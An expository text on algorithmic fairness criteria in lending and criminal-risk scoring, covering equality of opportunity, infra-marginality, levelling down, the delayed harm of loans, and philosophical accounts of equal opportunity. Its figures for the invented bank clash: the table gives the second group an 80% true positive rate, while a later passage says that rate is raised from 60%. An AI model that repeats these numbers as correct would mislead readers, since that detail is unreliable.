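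Suppose that a bank knows everyone's true chance of repayment and lends to all those above its break-even point of 0.7:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Good prospects | 50 people, 90% repay | 50 people, 80% repay |
| Poor prospects | 50 people, 10% repay | 50 people, 20% repay |
| Reliable borrowers | 50 | 50 |
| Reliable borrowers accepted | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |

The bank applies one standard to everyone and the base rates are equal, but the true positive rates differ by 10 points. To close this gap without making bad loans, the bank would have to refuse one in nine of the first group's good prospects, who each have a 90% chance of repaying, while accepting everyone in the second group who has an 80% chance.

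A lender's treatment of people close to the threshold shows whether it applies the same standard to everyone. A true positive rate also counts people far above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. They argue that decision-makers should estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat similarly risky people alike, rather than equalize these rates.

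Their main example uses data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Y = 1 means violent reoffending, so their false positive rate is the share of defendants who would not reoffend violently but whom a court would detain. In the terms used here, that is one minus the true positive rate. If a court detained everyone with an estimated risk above 25%, it would detain a larger share of the Black defendants who would not reoffend violently than of the white defendants who would not.

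The best thresholds for equalizing these shares are 17% for one group and 31% for the other. The paper assigns 17% to Black defendants, but the groups must be swapped, because it then concludes that white defendants would face too strict a standard. A court using 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants would detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above 25%. Any violence by those released would fall mostly on people in their own communities. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that both groups could be better off without the constraint.

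They also reject the claim that unequal error rates give decision-makers a reason to collect better data on the disadvantaged group. The risk scores ranked defendants of both races about equally well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. When they blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high and low risks together, the gap in error rates closed only once the area for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

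Changing who enters the data can also improve the rates without helping anybody. If prosecutors began charging many more Black people with minor drug crimes, courts would release most of them before trial because their risk of violence is low. The share of harmless Black defendants who are detained would fall, even though the new policy had harmed Black communities.

A single threshold is fair only if the risk estimates behind it are good, and a gap in true positive rates can reveal poor ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores people only by ZIP code. Within each ZIP code, Black and white applicants default equally often, so the score is calibrated, and the bank applies one threshold to everyone. Yet it refuses nearly all Black applicants, including the many who would repay, because they live in areas with high default rates. Measuring true positive rates would reveal the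 problem, but the gap alone would not be enough to tell whether poor estimates or a different distribution of true risk caused it.

### Equality by making one group worse off

A lender can equalize true positive rates by refusing reliable borrowers in the better-served group, without accepting anyone new. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, a term from a long philosophical debate about whether equality is valuable when nobody gains from it. They object to harming one group without helping the other.

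They reject levelling down for several reasons. In medicine, for example, the true positive rate may be the share of cancers that a test detects, so lowering it for one group means missing cancers in people the test could have helped. Levelling down can also stigmatize the groups it is supposed to help and weaken solidarity between groups. And it conflicts with most theories of distributive justice, including those that give priority to the worst off or require that everyone have enough.

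Adversarial training on the Adult data reduced the TPR gap almost entirely in this way, as the confusion matrices of Zhang and colleagues showed. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* provides further evidence, although its models limited the gap in acceptance rates instead of true positive rates. (Its "adversarial training" also means something different, namely protection against manipulated inputs.) On Adult, averaged over three runs, a moderate limit had these effects:

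| Model | Change in men's TPR | Change in women's TPR | Men's TPR minus women's, before | Men's TPR minus women's, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −15.8 points | +4.5 points | +17.3 points | −3.0 points |
| Small neural network | −11.2 points | +6.2 points | +8.7 points | −8.7 points |

The paper calls the change of sign an "equal-opportunity reversal". The reversal illustrates levelling down, but it is not an objection to equality of opportunity, because the models were not trained to satisfy that criterion. Since about 85% of the high earners in Adult are men, the logistic regression correctly classified about 20 fewer high-earning men for each additional high-earning woman it correctly classified. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also finds cases where constraints meant to promote fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

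Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. For true positive rates, the constraint would be

$$\mathrm{TPR}_a\ge c\quad\text{for every group } a$$

With c = 80%, the invented bank would leave the first group's rate unchanged and raise the second group's from 60% to 80%, which can be expensive. When the bank had only yes-or-no decisions, raising the second group's rate by lottery turned the bank's profit into a loss, while lowering the first group's rate cost far less. A method that equalizes the rates at the highest profit will therefore often lower one group's rate instead of raising the other's.

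Defenders of the equality constraint can answer that it does not always harm one group without helping another. With a good score, the best solution usually makes the standard stricter for one group and more lenient for the other. If a university has a fixed number of places, each place it withholds from one group can go to somebody in another. The objection applies most clearly where helping one person takes nothing from anyone else, as in much of medicine.

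### Loans that harm the borrower

Raising a group's true positive rate usually means lending to more people who default as well. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled what happens to borrowers afterwards. In their simulations, a person's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

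$$75p-150(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The invented bank, which breaks even at 0.7, makes no loans that harm the borrower on average as long as it maximizes profit. Under equality of opportunity, its threshold for the second group was 0.646. A borrower at that threshold loses about five points on average, so the constraint harms some of the people it was supposed to help.

Liu and colleagues define active harm as a fall in a group's average score. They prove that a lender who is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require never causes active harm by maximizing profit, but can cause it by enforcing either demographic parity or equality of opportunity. Such harm is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because the lender then gives up less money by lending too freely to that group than by becoming stricter with the majority.

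Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This happens if a profit-maximizing lender accepts a smaller share of that group than of the other group, but a larger share of its reliable borrowers. Equalizing the true positive rates then lowers the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate further.

In a simulation with the 2003 credit scores, equality of opportunity caused no active harm, whether a default cost the lender four or ten times what a repaid loan earned. At four times, it changed the average score of Black borrowers by about as much as profit maximization did, while demographic parity lowered that average. At ten times, demographic parity caused no active harm either. The evidence against equality of opportunity is therefore a proof that it can harm a group, but no such harm occurred in the simulation, which is the closest thing to real data.

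The model covers one round of lending and includes only effects on credit scores. It assumes a refusal has no effect, so it leaves out what a reliable borrower loses by not getting a car or a house. More lending is also more likely to help a group if the lender underestimates its scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that lenders who can predict these effects instead choose the policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, subject to a limit on lost profit.

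### What the name promises

In political philosophy, "equality of opportunity" covers several ideals. The formal version requires that positions be open to everyone and that selectors judge applicants only by relevant merit. In a 1962 example, Bernard Williams imagined a society that gives great prestige to warriors, who must be very strong. At first only the sons of wealthy families may join them. Reformers open the competition to all, but wealthy families still supply almost all the warriors because the poor are undernourished. The competition now meets the formal requirement, yet few would say that a poor child has an equal opportunity to become a warrior.

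Substantive versions of equality of opportunity also concern how people acquire their qualifications. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

Hardt and colleagues' criterion is closer to formal equality of opportunity. Williams's reformed society satisfies it because a perfect test of strength has a true positive rate of 100% among both rich and poor. But the criterion is stricter than formal equality in one respect. A bank that judges everyone honestly by the same evidence can still fail it if that evidence is less informative about reliable borrowers in one group.

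In *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML*, Heidari and colleagues (2019) separate a person's circumstances, such as race or sex, from effort, which stands for whatever the person may fairly be held accountable for. In the model they associate with Rawls, people who have made the same effort must have the same distribution of benefits whatever their circumstances. If A stands for circumstances, Y for effort and Ŷ for the benefit, this is equalized odds, and applying it only to people with Y = 1 gives equality of opportunity. Anyone who defends the criterion on these grounds must therefore accept that the true label measures what people are accountable for, which is hard to do if people default because they were born poor.

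Heidari and colleagues also consider a luck-egalitarian model based on the work of the economist John Roemer. Because circumstances affect effort itself, the model compares people who hold the same rank within their own group. If a bank gave people of equal rank the same chance of a loan, the two groups' acceptance rates would have to match. This is demographic parity, which is costly for the lender when base rates differ. So the dispute between the two criteria is partly about whether lenders should bear the cost of correcting disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

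Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. He imagines people in two rooms, where each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A rule that predicts heads whenever the marked chance is above one half seems perfectly fair, because it uses all the relevant information and does not depend on which room a person is in. But if the coins in one room are marked 0.9 and 0.1 and those in the other 0.6 and 0.4, in equal numbers, the true positive rates are 90% and 60%. Hedden concludes that, of the standard statistical criteria he examines, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

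The example is a good argument against treating every TPR gap as an injustice. It is less help to a bank, because a bank can't observe a person's true chance of repaying a loan. Its estimates depend on the features it collected and the loans it made in the past, and a fault in either may cause a gap. Unlike rooms, race and sex have long been grounds for refusing people loans and jobs, so a lender has reason to look for such faults before assuming that the gap is harmless.
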